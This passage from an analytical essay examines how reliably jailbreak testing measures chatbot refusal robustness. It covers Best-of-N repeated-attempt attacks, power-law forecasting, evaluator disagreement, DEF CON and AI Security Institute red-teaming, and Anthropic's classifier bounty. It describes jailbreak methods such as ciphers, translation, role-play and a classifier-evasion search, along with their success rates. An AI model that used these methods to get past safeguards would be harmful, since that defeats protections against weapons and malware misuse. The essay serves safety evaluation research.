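His remaining complaints are about what a single count of defects leaves out. Exploratory testers normally return to the same area several times and use what they learned on the first visit, and none of the three studies tested that. The researchers also didn't watch how the students worked. Itkonen and colleagues later filmed eight professional testers in twelve sessions of real work at software companies. One in five of the failures these testers noticed appeared while they were testing something else.

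The testers in the filmed sessions had no written list of expected results, so they recognised failures from what they knew about the software and its users' work. Of the failures they recognised through knowledge of the users' field, 80% took at most one input or action to trigger. Someone without that knowledge could have triggered these failures too, but might not have noticed anything wrong. The same probably applies to chatbots. A chemist might notice a dangerous detail in an answer that another user takes for a harmless summary.

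Expertise is not always necessary, however. Itkonen reports a study of 4,923 defect reports at three software companies, in which specialised testers filed only 10%. Customers filed 18%, even though one company's count excluded them. Itkonen and Mäntylä describe a multinational company that had two days to test a web publishing system before putting it into use. It gave the job to 14 people, mostly ordinary users with two days' training. They reported about 150 defects, which was enough for the company to postpone the launch and spend three months fixing the worst 65.

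### How many testers are enough

If one tester misses most of the defects, the obvious remedy is to add more testers. Researchers who study usability, meaning how easily people can use a product, have argued for decades about how many are enough. In *A mathematical model of the finding of usability problems* (1993), Nielsen and Landauer proposed that n testers will together find this share of the problems:

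1 − (1 − λ)^n

Here λ is the chance that one tester finds a given problem. The same formula gives the chance of at least one success in n independent attempts on a chatbot. Nielsen put the typical λ at 31%, and at that rate five testers find 84% of the problems. Many designers took this to mean that five users are enough.

Faulkner challenged the five-user rule in *Beyond the five-user assumption* (2003), using results from 60 people who tested the same system. When Faulkner drew random groups of five from the 60, some groups had found 99% of the problems and others only 55%. With groups of ten, the worst group had found 80%. The average for groups of five was close to Nielsen's figure, but a company tests with only one group and can't tell whether that group found most of the problems.

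The formula also tends to overestimate how many problems a group will find, because it treats all problems as equally easy to find. Five testers often find the same easy problems and miss the same hard ones. In a study of usability inspections by Fölstad, included in the review by Mäntylä and Itkonen, people who knew the users' line of work each found 25% of the problems on average. The formula predicts that five of them would find 76% together, but they found 55%. Usability specialists each found 40% on average, for which the formula predicts 92% for a group of five, but they found 68%.

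The jEdit results follow the same pattern. Mäntylä and Itkonen combined the results of students from the two years to estimate what groups would have found. Five students with one two-hour slot each found 71% more defects than one student who worked for about ten hours without a time limit. Students without a time limit averaged 11.5 defects, so the group of five found about 20 of the 48, or 41%. Individual students in the time-limited sessions found about 16%, so the formula predicts 58% for five.

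Even so, five people with two hours each did much better than one person with ten. The two groups came from different years and worked under different conditions, so the comparison is imperfect, but there are good reasons to expect the result. The review cites research in which people were four times as likely to think of tests that would confirm their first idea as tests that might refute it. Someone working alone for ten hours may stay with the same idea throughout. A practitioner in the focus groups for *Exploratory Testing* (2017) noticed that the team found new defects whenever new people joined.

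A second tester may help more than a second technique. Mäntylä and Itkonen describe an experiment by Wood and colleagues on small programs, in which one tester found 56.5% of the defects on average. Two testers using the same technique found 72.1%, and two using different techniques found 74.8%. Following Hamlet and Taylor's advice to spread tests across several classes, the ransomware user would try five approaches. Given the experiment's results, the user could also ask four friends to try, without telling them what has already failed.

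How much the friends would add depends on λ, each person's chance of finding a way through in half an hour, which nobody knows for a chatbot's safeguards. If λ were 31%, five people would have about an 85% chance of finding at least one way through. If it were 1%, they would have only a 5% chance, and it would take 189 people to reach 85%.

### From defects to jailbreaks

These experiments give some support to informal probing, because they show that people without a script can find real faults quickly and that different people find different ones. They also show that a capable person can miss many faults in 90 minutes, even in a familiar program with a user's guide at hand. But a jailbreak differs from a software defect in ways that limit how far the numbers apply to refusal robustness.

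The 16% figure for jEdit was calculated by dividing by a list of 48 defects. That list was incomplete, and the researchers added to it whenever a student reported a genuine defect they hadn't known about, but it was finite and changed slowly. There is no such list for jailbreaks. Someone can phrase the same trick in thousands of ways, and it isn't clear whether those count as one weakness or thousands. A company can count how many prohibited requests a tester got the model to fulfill, but it can't calculate what share of the possible ways to do so the tester found.

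The students also had an easier goal than the ransomware user, who wanted one particular output and got nothing. Any of dozens of defects counted as a success, and nearly every student could expect to find several. On the features with 48 defects, a student who found none would have been about three standard deviations below the average. The jEdit studies measure how many defects testers miss when they do find some, but contain very little information about sessions that find none. Itkonen and Mäntylä warn against applying their results to software with very few defects, and a well-protected model may be similar. A session that found nothing would be surprising on a program as faulty as jEdit, so it would be fair to infer that the tested program was better than jEdit, but not how much better.

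Ordinary software also behaves more consistently than a chatbot. Afzal and colleagues counted a defect only if they could reproduce it, and classed the rest as false reports. That rule suits a text editor, which normally does the same thing when someone repeats the same steps. Exploratory testers do sometimes struggle to reproduce a failure, but often because they kept poor notes or because it followed a long series of actions. A chatbot can refuse the same prompt it answered a minute earlier, so anyone applying the rule to chatbots would usually class a jailbreak that works one time in fifty as a false report.

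Finally, nobody was trying to exploit jEdit. A fault that testers miss in a text editor affects the users who happen to run into it, and each fix improves the program for someone. Finding and fixing 16% of the defects is therefore worthwhile, even though 84% remain. Someone attacking a model looks for the faults that testers missed and needs only one that works. Closing the routes that a casual tester finds in 90 minutes still helps, because attackers then need more time or skill, but the attackers who matter most would probably have looked beyond those routes anyway.

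## Asking the same thing again, and judging the answers

An attacker can send the same wording again, and a program can do so thousands of times. The ransomware user sent each of twenty wordings once. One answer per prompt is a fairly good guide to how a model usually behaves. Larsen compared single answers from Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, with the most common verdict over twenty answers to the same prompt, and the two agreed 92.5% of the time.

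One answer is a much poorer guide to whether asking again would work. In 454 of Larsen's pairings of prompt and model, about 13% of the total, the model complied fully at least once in twenty answers. The median expected number of tries before the first success in those pairings was two. Many of these pairings probably involved requests for copyrighted text, which the models often answered, so the median for something like ransomware may be much higher.

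### Best-of-N jailbreaking

*Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024) describes an automated attack that repeats a request with variations. A program makes small random changes to the text of the request, for instance to its capitalisation, and sends the result to the model. An evaluator checks the answer, and the program repeats the process until it succeeds or has made N attempts. It doesn't use the content of the refusals, so this is a static attack and a blind search.

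"Best-of-N Jailbreaking" reports a test of repeated asking on 159 requests from HarmBench, a standard collection of requests that models should refuse. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered only one (0.6%) when asked once in the original wording. When given 100 altered versions of each request, it answered 41% of the requests at least once, and with 10,000 versions it answered 78%. GPT-4o reached 50% after 100 attempts, at a cost of $9, and 89% after 10,000. People reviewed every answer that the automated evaluator had flagged and counted those that contained relevant information, even if incomplete.

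Over 500 attempts, randomly altering the prompt succeeded on 3.5 to 22 times as many requests as resending it unchanged, depending on the model. Resending an identical prompt is therefore a weaker test than varying it slightly, even if the variations look pointless.

Success also rose in a regular way, close to the power law

−ln(ASR) = aN^(−b)

where a and b are constants for each model. Each tenfold increase in N multiplies −ln(ASR) by the same factor. If b were 0.3, an attack that succeeded on 25% of requests at some number of attempts would succeed on about 50% with ten times as many, and on 71% with a hundred times as many. Hughes and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 1,000 text attempts and predicted the ASR at 10,000 with an average error of 4.4 percentage points.

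The models are all from 2024, and for Google's models the team turned off an optional safety filter, as an attacker would. The percentages don't carry over to current products. The shape of the curve is more useful, because later researchers worked out what causes it.

### Why some requests hold out

For any single request, the independent-attempt formula predicts that the chance of getting only refusals shrinks exponentially with the number of attempts. A power law declines much more slowly. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, checked the data from Best-of-N and found that individual requests followed the exponential pattern. The average across requests fell more slowly because the requests varied in difficulty, and a few were extremely hard.

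Suppose half of all requests succeed on 10% of attempts and the other half on 0.1%. After 100 attempts at each request, nearly all the easy requests have succeeded but only 10% of the hard ones, for an overall ASR of 55%. After 1,000 attempts, the ASR is still 82%. If every request instead had the average chance, about 5%, the ASR would pass 99% by the hundredth attempt.

Schaeffer and colleagues proved that a power law appears only when very hard requests are common enough. Specifically, for p near zero, the number of requests with success probability p has to vary as p^(b−1). Llama 3 8B was an exception consistent with this explanation, because its attack success rate rose faster than a power law and it had no group of very hard requests. Every request succeeded within the budget.

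How hard it is to get past a refusal seems to depend partly on the request. Hughes and colleagues ranked requests by how many attempts each one took, and the rankings correlated at 0.6 to 0.8 for most pairs of models. A user who tests one request doesn't know where it falls in that ranking.

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, turned this into a forecasting method. They assume that the success probability p varies between requests according to a Beta(α, β) distribution, a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. The smaller α is, the more requests have a p very close to zero. A request with probability p survives N attempts with probability (1 − p)^N. Averaging that over the Beta distribution gives the share of requests that survive:

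Γ(α+β)Γ(β+N) / [Γ(β)Γ(α+β+N)]

Here Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions, so that Γ(4) = 3 × 2 × 1 = 6. When N is large, Γ(β+N)/Γ(α+β+N) is close to N^(−α), and so

ASR@N ≈ 1 − [Γ(α+β)/Γ(β)] N^(−α)

To test their estimates, Feng and colleagues simulated data with α = 0.4 and β = 4. These values illustrate the formula and don't describe any particular model. The average success rate on one attempt is α/(α+β) = 0.4/4.4, or about 9%. Γ(4.4) is about 10.14, so the fraction in the formula is 10.14/6, or 1.69. At 100 attempts, N^(−α) is 0.158, and multiplying it by 1.69 leaves 27% of requests unbroken, for an ASR of 73%. At 1,000 attempts, N^(−α) is 0.063 and the ASR is 89%.

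| Attempts per request | ASR if requests differ, α = 0.4 and β = 4 | ASR if every request has the average chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 9% |
| 20 | 52% | 85% |
| 100 | 73% | Over 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 89% | Nearly 100% |

The first two rows of the middle column use the exact expression, because the approximation is poor for very small N and gives a negative number at N = 1.

Suppose the ransomware request came from this invented population. Twenty refusals would lower the estimated chance of success on the next attempt from 9% to 1.6%, but the chance of at least one success in the following 980 attempts would still be 78%. The user would learn that the request probably succeeds less often than average, and very little about whether the model would keep refusing a program that kept trying.

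### How well the forecasts work

Feng and colleagues tested the method on the same 159 requests, using all twelve combinations of three attacks, two models (Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4.1-mini) and two evaluators. They used 100 attempts per request to predict the ASR at 1,000. The version that worked best multiplies the measured share of requests still unbroken after 100 attempts by (100/1,000)^α, so only α has to be fitted.

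The new method's average error was 1.66 percentage points. Its worst error was about 6 points, when it predicted 82.5% and the true figure was 88.6%. A simpler method, which puts each request's observed success rate into the independent-attempt formula, missed by 12.04 points on average. It fails because it estimates a success rate of zero for any request with no successes in 100 attempts, and so predicts that the request will never succeed. Users make the same mistake when they conclude from a run of refusals that the model will always refuse.

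This is a good result, but it required 15,900 attempts for each combination, which would take about 400 hours at the ransomware user's pace. Fewer requests can be enough, since the average error was still only 2.9 points with 40. No formula can produce a forecast like this from one request, because one request gives no information about how much requests differ.

The experiments also showed that an attack that does worse on the first attempt can do better over many. Against GPT-4.1-mini, the random alterations from Best-of-N started out behind an attack in which a trained model adds text to the request, but overtook it by 15 attempts. At 1,000 attempts, by the HarmBench evaluator's count, the random alterations had succeeded on 93% of requests and the trained attack on 75%. A user who tries two methods once each and drops the weaker one could easily drop the one that would have worked with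 more attempts.

The method assumes that each request has a fixed probability of success, that attempts on it are independent, and that the probabilities roughly follow a Beta distribution. The fitted numbers apply only to the attack, model, evaluator and set of requests that produced them. Attempts are not independent if the attacker learns from refusals, which usually makes later attempts more likely to succeed, or if the company notices the attempts, which makes later ones less likely to succeed. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn et al., 2026) excluded commercial models partly because submitting harmful text frequently got accounts suspended.

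A Beta curve also gives every request a probability of succeeding above zero, so the forecast always approaches 100% as N grows. This follows from the assumed shape of the curve and isn't evidence that every request would eventually succeed.

The exact shape of the curve is also disputed. In *Escaping Alignment*, Biroli (2026) argues that b increases slowly with the number of attempts, so attackers who make many attempts do better than a fixed power law predicts. Biroli fitted this approach and the Beta method to 100 random variations of each request on two small Qwen models, then extrapolated to 10,000. Biroli's forecasts of the share of requests still unbroken were typically off by a factor of about 1.2, compared with 1.7 and 1.9 for the Beta method. The main experiment varied requests by adding noise to the model's internal representation of the prompt, which an outside user of a commercial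 product can't do, but a check with altered text gave similar results. The dispute hardly matters for judging a short test, because under both accounts the first twenty attempts are a small and unrepresentative part of the curve.

### The same answers under three evaluators

In October 2026, Nguyen and colleagues showed how much all these success rates depend on the evaluator. They ran eight published attacks against three small open models (Llama 2-7B, Vicuna-7B and Qwen3-8B), using 50 requests from AdvBench, another standard collection. Three evaluators then scored the results.

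The keyword check counts a response as a success if it contains no phrases from a list of refusal phrases. The fine-tuned classifier, trained on people's preferences between pairs of answers, gives each response a risk score. The StrongREJECT evaluator is a larger model, Qwen3-30B, that follows a published scoring guide. It scores a refusal as zero. It rates any other response from 1 to 5 on how specific it is and from 1 to 5 on how convincing it is, and counts the response as a success if the two ratings average more than 3.

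| Attack, averaged over the three models | Keyword check | Fine-tuned classifier | StrongREJECT evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into a low-resource language | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| Repeated rewriting | 88.0% | 15.3% | 22.7% |
| Layered fictional scenario | 66.0% | 0% | 37.3% |
| Persuasion | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
| Average of all eight attacks | 68.3% | 20.0% | 26.8% |
| No attack, one answer | 12.7% | 1.3% | 8.0% |

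The attack translates the request into a low-resource language, one with relatively little text for a model to learn from, and translates the answer back. It ranked best of the eight attacks by the keyword check but worst by the StrongREJECT evaluator. Nguyen and colleagues read the 50 final responses from Vicuna and found that 31 merely translated the request back into English, without refusing it or helping with anything.

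The evaluators don't run consistently from lenient to strict, so one can't simply correct for a difference in strictness. The fine-tuned classifier found no successes for the fictional scenario, where the StrongREJECT evaluator found 56 in 150, but it found far more than StrongREJECT did for translation.

The number of attempts could reverse a ranking here too. On Vicuna, rewriting led the fictional scenario by 64% to 32% when rewriting could generate up to 25 responses per request and the fictional scenario only one. With at most five responses each, the fictional scenario led by 66% to 16%. The change also cut rewriting from up to five separate searches to one, so the response limit may not explain the whole reversal.

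When the evaluators sent each unchanged request to Llama 2 a hundred times, they reported success on 100%, 80% and 50% of requests, in the same order as the table. The 100% means only that every request drew at least one response without a listed refusal phrase. Some of those responses were incoherent text that happened to contain words from the request.

The rates deserve little weight. Llama 2 and Vicuna date from 2023, all three models are small, and Nguyen and colleagues ran the full experiment once. Nobody checked the StrongREJECT evaluator against human labels in this setting, and the model it uses also helped to run two of the attacks. But the evaluators disagree too much for these weaknesses to explain the gap, and other researchers have found similar problems using human judgements as the standard.

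### How evaluators fail under attack

Schwinn and colleagues collected 6,642 responses to jailbreak attempts on four open models. An automated evaluator had flagged all of them as harmful, but people who graded each one judged only 1,437 (22%) harmful. On a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, four other automated evaluators were on average only slightly better than chance. These evaluators' ratings had matched people's well when developers validated them on more ordinary text, but attacks tend to produce strange and garbled responses.

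The more answers an evaluator judges, the more likely it is to raise a false alarm. If it wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers, the chance of at least one false alarm is 18% in twenty harmless answers and 63% in a hundred. An attack that stops at the first flagged answer will therefore count some harmless answers as successes, along with the model's real failures. Schwinn and colleagues found that Best-of-N was especially prone to this. The Best-of-N team anticipated the problem and so read the flagged answers themselves, but later users of the method often rely on the automated score.

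Automated evaluators also miss harmful answers, which gets less attention because researchers seldom read the responses an evaluator has passed. Biroli had people grade 500 responses without seeing the automated verdicts. They agreed with 14% of one evaluator's flags and 79% of another's. Of the responses that both evaluators had passed, the graders judged 3% harmful, with a plausible range of 1 to 9%. That percentage is small, but it applies to a very large number of responses. The less accurate evaluator flagged only 4.4% of all responses, and most of those flags were wrong. If the sample was representative, the harmful answers that both evaluators missed probably outnumbered the ones they caught.

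### Reading the answers by eye

The ransomware user can read every reply, which is an advantage over most of these evaluators. But a person in a hurry tends to judge replies roughly as the keyword check does, by looking for an apology at the start and counting anything else as a success.

An answer can be harmless even if the model doesn't refuse. A model asked for ransomware might explain how such attacks usually begin, write a harmless program that encrypts one test file, or restate the request at length. Schwinn and colleagues gave their graders a five-point scale with a level for answers that appear to engage but redirect or leave out what matters. They counted answers at that level as harmless.

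The opposite mistake is to stop reading at the refusal, because a model can write that it cannot assist with illegal activity and then assist with it in the next paragraph. Their scale also has a level for answers that largely comply while expressing doubts, adding disclaimers or calling the whole thing hypothetical, and they counted those as harmful. In the experiment by Nguyen and colleagues, persuasion succeeded against Vicuna on 46 of 50 requests by the keyword check, but on all 50 by the StrongREJECT evaluator. For each of the other four requests, every response contained a refusal phrase, but the StrongREJECT evaluator rated at least one response as specific and convincing help.

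With a written scale and some practice, people can tell compliance from refusal fairly consistently. When Schwinn and colleagues reviewed 90 of the assignments they had given to outside graders, they agreed with 95% of the decisions about whether a response was harmful. However, the graders were judging whether the model had gone along with the request, so a malicious program counted as harmful even if it would not run. Judging whether the model produced working ransomware is harder, and a user can't do it by reading the response unless they know a good deal about malware.

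### Jailbreaks that work once

A prompt that genuinely gets past a model's refusals once may fail the next time. Hughes and colleagues took the altered prompts that had worked and sent each one another hundred times. On average, the same prompt worked again only 15% of the time on Gemini 1.5 Pro and 46% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with the other models in between. Most of these prompts had first worked more by chance than because they reliably got past the model's refusals.

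Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026), in *The Great Pretender*, argue that published success rates are inflated because they count successes that came from chance. They tested four attacks on five open models with between 1 and 70 billion parameters, and counted a jailbreak only if the evaluator returned ten verdicts of "harmful" in a row. Success rates were 12 to 24 percentage points lower than with a single verdict. For one attack, the rate fell from 96% to 80%.

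Most of the evidence for their argument concerns unreliable evaluators rather than unreliable jailbreaks. When they removed the randomness from the evaluator, the drop disappeared, and they conclude that inconsistent verdicts caused all of it. Larsen saw a milder form of this inconsistency. For 9 of 154 prompts to which Qwen 2.5 had given five identical answers, the evaluator did not give all five the same label. The best evidence that jailbreaks themselves are unreliable is still the 2024 resending test, which used models that are now old.

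The obvious way to check a suspected jailbreak is to send the same prompt several more times, each in a new conversation. If every repeat fails, that is weak evidence that the first success wasn't real. A prompt that works 30% of the time would fail ten times in a row only about 3% of the time, but one that works 15% of the time would do so about 20% of the time.

An unreliable jailbreak is still useful to a patient attacker. If a task takes ten steps and the jailbreak works 30% of the time on each, an attacker who can retry each step needs about 33 attempts on average to finish. The extra attempts matter mainly where a company limits or monitors use, since each one gives the company another chance to notice.

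### Whether jailbroken answers are worse

Even a compliant, repeatable answer might be a poor one. Earlier researchers described a "jailbreak tax", a drop in a model's performance that occurs because the jailbreak takes effort to follow. For example, if a user has to disguise a request in code, the model must decode it before working on the question. A large enough drop in performance would give companies some protection even after their safeguards fail.

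In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) applied 28 jailbreaks to five Claude models and gave them five sets of multiple-choice questions, mostly about biology. Many of the jailbreaks came from experienced testers who had attacked deployed safeguards. For each jailbreak, the team tried ten ways of asking and kept the best score, so the results describe an attacker who puts some effort into the wording.

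The smallest model, Haiku 4.5, lost 33.1% of its normal score on average. Opus 4.6, the most capable of the five, lost 7.7% when set to reason for as long as possible. Nineteen of the jailbreaks used ciphers, and much of the difference came from the weaker models' failure to decode them. Jailbreaks that relied on role-play or planted instructions lowered scores very little for every model above Haiku. Scores fell more on questions that needed reasoning than on questions of recall, with average losses of 21.8% on the most reasoning-heavy set and 12.0% on the least.

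The strongest attack was also among those that hurt performance least. It used an automated search to find text that gets a prompt past Anthropic's safeguard classifiers, and it reduced the best model's score by only 2%. With that text attached, 92 to 100% of a set of 25 harmful biology prompts got through on the three models that had these classifiers. Zhu and colleagues conclude that companies shouldn't count on jailbreaks degrading a model's answers when they argue that the model is safe. This conclusion is easier to believe because the opposite one would benefit Anthropic.

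A multiple-choice score is not enough to show that a model can produce a working weapon or program. In a preliminary test on a task that required the model to act over many steps, a smaller set of jailbreaks reduced performance by 40% on average, even in a version of Opus 4.6 trained to be helpful without the usual refusals. Writing ransomware is more like that task than like answering a multiple-choice question, so a jailbreak might leave the model with code that doesn't work even if it barely affects the model's knowledge. The user would have to test the code to find out.

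## From fifty minutes to thousands of hours: how long people needed

Researchers can count a program's attempts exactly, but they usually report human testing in hours because people stop to think, read and give up on ideas. Published times range from minutes to thousands of hours, partly because the testers had very different goals.

### Fifty minutes each at DEF CON

The closest thing to a large measurement of informal probing was a contest in August 2023 at DEF CON, a hacker convention in Las Vegas. Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages* reports that 2,244 people tried to make eight language models misbehave, including models from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each person had 50 minutes to complete as many of 21 tasks as they could, and the top three scorers each won a graphics card worth about $4,500.

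Participants sent about 37 prompts each on average, close to the ransomware user's pace of twenty in half an hour. The organisers' slides, *Generative Red Team Challenge*, report 17,469 conversations. Participants submitted 6,384 of these as successes, and graders accepted 2,702, or 15% of all conversations and 1.2 per person. If everyone used the full 50 minutes, that is one accepted success per 42 minutes of testing.

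The graders accepted 42% of the submissions as successes (the slides give 45%, which doesn't match their totals). This figure measures how often participants were right, by the graders' standard, when they claimed a success. It is not an attack success rate, because participants chose which conversations to submit. Some may have submitted doubtful cases in the hope of points. The three winners were much better judges, with 58 of their 72 submissions accepted.

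Many of the tasks had nothing to do with refusals. In nine of the 21, which made up 38% of the conversations, people tried to get a factual error or a contradiction, such as wrong arithmetic, an invented mountain range or a US law that doesn't exist. In another four, they tried to get things like a claim to be human or bad advice about passwords. The remaining eight tasks made up 45% of the conversations, and most involved trying to get something a model should withhold, such as a hidden credit card number. Only one task, getting detailed instructions for watching someone without their knowledge, closely resembles the ransomware request. It accounted for 6% of the conversations.

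The overall success rate therefore probably overstates how easily people got past refusals. ITPro Today's *Hackers Competed to Uncover AI Chatbots' Weaknesses* reports that the chatbots were rather hard to trick into breaking their own rules but very easy to lead into inaccuracies. OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024) reproduces the organisers' explanation that some companies supplied research models with little safety training, while others supplied systems with extra safety layers. The dataset doesn't show these differences because it doesn't label which company's model produced which answer. The rates are for a mixture of 2023 systems and can't be applied to a current product.

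### Ten minutes, then seven hours

The red team at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has a harder goal. Its members pose as attackers and look for universal jailbreaks that extract prohibited answers about as accurate as those of a similar model with no safeguards. The institute's December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two leading systems, released six months apart, on requests about biological misuse. An expert broke the first in ten minutes using a weakness that was already public. The second took more than seven hours, roughly 40 times as long, and required a new jailbreak. But the institute had still found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested.

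We have only one time for each system, so luck could explain part of the difference. If success came at random and at the same average rate on both systems, the second search would take at least 42 times as long as the first with probability 1/(1 + 42), or about 2%. Luck alone is therefore unlikely to explain the difference, and the failure of known attacks on the second system is further evidence of a real improvement.

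Some of the increase may not be progress over time. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* describes it as a change between model generations, but the two systems may have come from different companies. Davies, who leads the institute's red team, said the latest models from some providers took about 30 minutes to break and those from others about five hours. That tenfold difference between providers could account for much of the 40-fold increase.

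Davies calls the time needed a "pretty rough metric". For one model, the team took about five hours to find a jailbreak for biological misuse and about ten minutes for other kinds of harm. The institute explains that companies build some safeguards for a single category of request, so a user who gets a model to write something offensive in ten minutes learns very little about its protection against requests for biological weapons. Even within a category, the institute found that models answered some malicious requests without any jailbreak.

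A model's general ability is also a poor guide to how well it resists attack. In data from a public competition, scores on a difficult science test explained only about 10% of the variation in resistance. The institute attributes most of the improvement to the effort companies put into their defences.

The institute's later published times are for cyber jailbreaks, so they don't continue the biological series. In spring 2026, its experts developed a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in six hours. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that it worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, including tasks with many steps. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but the institute could not verify how well the final version worked. For GPT-5.6, the security vendor Penligent, citing OpenAI's documentation, reports that the institute found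 universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of pre-launch testing, some within hours. OpenAI reproduced and mitigated the specific attacks, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones.

Expert hours also leave out the testers' special access and automated tools. OpenAI has described giving the institute's testers unreleased versions of its safeguards, models with some protections removed, and access to its safety monitors' reasoning. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes the red team responding to one system's refusal by using a custom algorithm to send it thousands of automated questions and prompts. An outsider with only a chat window might need far longer than six hours to find the same jailbreak, or might never find it.

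### Three thousand hours without a universal jailbreak

Anthropic ran a much longer test in 2024 on a prototype that used safeguard classifiers to screen what went into and came out of Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025, *Constitutional Classifiers*). Anthropic invited 405 of 800 applicants to attack it and offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that got answers to ten prohibited questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An estimated 183 took an active part, meaning they sent at least 15 prompts and the classifiers blocked them at least three times.

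Over two months, the participants submitted 113 reports of jailbreaks. No report contained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail that a model without safeguards would give. Nine contained that much detail on more than six questions. When Sharma and colleagues required detail similar to the unguarded model's, no report met the standard on more than five questions, and no participant met it on more than six, even with all their reports combined.

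Even the partial successes may look better than they were. An automated grader compared each answer with a list of expected technical points, and some participants scored well with long, rambling answers or by changing a question into a more innocent one. But Sharma and colleagues also set aside one report that at first appeared to contain a universal jailbreak, because a flaw in the software around the model had let through up to 128 tokens, or pieces of words, after the classifier had flagged an answer. Excluding the report makes sense in a study of classifiers, though an attacker who exploited the same flaw in a commercial product would still have the answers.

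The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, so the test measured a level of protection that few customers would have accepted.

To turn a test like this into a limit on risk, let r be the average number of successes per hour of testing. If r is constant, the probability of no success in T hours is e^(−rT). By the same reasoning as the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on r is about

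3/T

After 3,000 hours without a success, the upper bound is one universal jailbreak per 1,000 hours. That is a fairly strong result against one person, who would have at most about a 0.4% chance of success in four hours. It is much weaker against many attackers. If a thousand people with the same skills each spent ten hours on the model, the bound would still allow ten successes.

Sharma and colleagues estimated the number of hours from usage logs and adjusted it using participants' own reports, which they warn may make it too high. Their central estimate was 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417. Across that interval, the bound ranges from one success per 1,080 hours to one per 2,470. Counting the software flaw as a success would loosen the bound for 3,000 hours to about one success per 630 hours.

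### The public demonstration

In February 2025, Anthropic ran a week-long public demonstration in which participants had to get a guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet to answer eight questions about chemical weapons, one level at a time. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a web post with the same title as the paper, reports that nobody cleared all eight levels in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged that one of them, a two-person team, had found a universal jailbreak. It considered another participant's jailbreak borderline because it needed parts of the answer to the last question and substantial changes for some of the others. The remaining two got all eight answers without a universal jailbreak.

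Anthropic's headline figures for the demonstration are 339 participants and about 3,700 hours, which gives one universal jailbreak per 3,700 hours. That is well below one per 1,000 hours, the highest rate that the bounty programme's results could not rule out. At the demonstration's rate, a 3,000-hour test would find no universal jailbreak about 44% of the time. The programme's clean record is therefore no reason to think that the earlier prototype had no universal jailbreaks, or even that it had fewer than the demonstration's system.

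One success is too few to estimate the rate precisely. The 95% interval runs from about one per 660 hours to one per 146,000. Counting the four participants who got every answer by any means gives a somewhat firmer rate of one per 925 hours. At that rate, the chance of no success in 3,000 hours would be only about 4%, so the prototype may have been harder to beat by a combination of methods. But this is weak evidence, because the questions and grading rules differed.

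Anthropic explains in a footnote that it counted only the 339 people who passed at least one level, to focus on those with some jailbreaking experience. In total, 13,960 people used the demonstration for an estimated 10,000 hours or more. The 13,621 who never got past the first question spent roughly half an hour each on average.

These people are probably the best available comparison for the ransomware user, and there are far more of them than at DEF CON. Many no doubt typed a few prompts and left, so the average hides a wide range of effort. About 97.6% of those who tried the system failed at the first question, even though it had a universal jailbreak. If a perfectly protected system would have stopped everyone, one person's failure is only 1.02 times as likely with that system as with this one.

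Anthropic argues that the demonstration was easier than a real attack in two ways. An automated grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, which someone trying to make a chemical weapon could learn only by following the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas in a real product it could investigate users who repeatedly set them off and fix weaknesses as it found them. Both points are reasonable. Participants in the earlier programme had received less feedback, since they got only one retry after learning which answers had passed.

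Anthropic has since tested a successor. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Persic and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 1,700 hours of testing in which no attack got fully detailed answers to all eight target questions. With 1,700 hours, the upper bound on the success rate is one per 570 hours, which is looser than the bound from the original programme. The new system may well be stronger, but the testing hours alone can't establish that.

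### What an hour without success rules out

The same formula gives the chance that a tester finds nothing in a session of a given length. The first three rows of the table use average times of ten minutes, seven hours and 300 hours, and the last uses the demonstration's rate. The first two averages are each based on a single measurement by the institute, so they are only illustrative.

| Average time to a universal jailbreak | Nothing found in 30 minutes | Nothing found in 1 hour | Nothing found in 8 hours |
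|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 5% | 0.2% | Almost 0% |
| 7 hours | 93% | 87% | 32% |
| 300 hours | 99.8% | 99.7% | 97% |
| 3,700 hours | 99.99% | 99.97% | 99.8% |

An expert who fails to break a model in an hour can be confident that it isn't one that experts break in ten minutes. But an hour without success is also likely with a model that takes experts seven hours to break, and with one that takes them 300. The result favours the 300-hour model by only 1.15 to 1. It would take about 21 hours without success to favour that model by 20 to 1, and about 1,000 hours to tell a 300-hour model from a 3,000-hour one with the same confidence.

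The table assumes that success is equally likely in every hour, but the demonstration suggests otherwise. If four successes fell at random over seven days of equal effort, the chance of all four coming in the last two days would be (2/7)^4, or about 1 in 150. Effort was surely not equal, since Anthropic announced cash prizes of $10,000 and $20,000 only on the third day. Participants also had to clear the levels in order, and presumably learned from failed attempts. A tester who needs several hours to understand the safeguards has almost no chance of success in the first hour, so an early failure is even less informative than the table implies.

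For the same reason, the bound from 3,000 hours doesn't describe one person working that long. At the central estimate, bounty programme participants averaged 26 hours each. Someone working full time for a year might try things that nobody has time to build in 26 hours.

### Why one tester's hour is not another's

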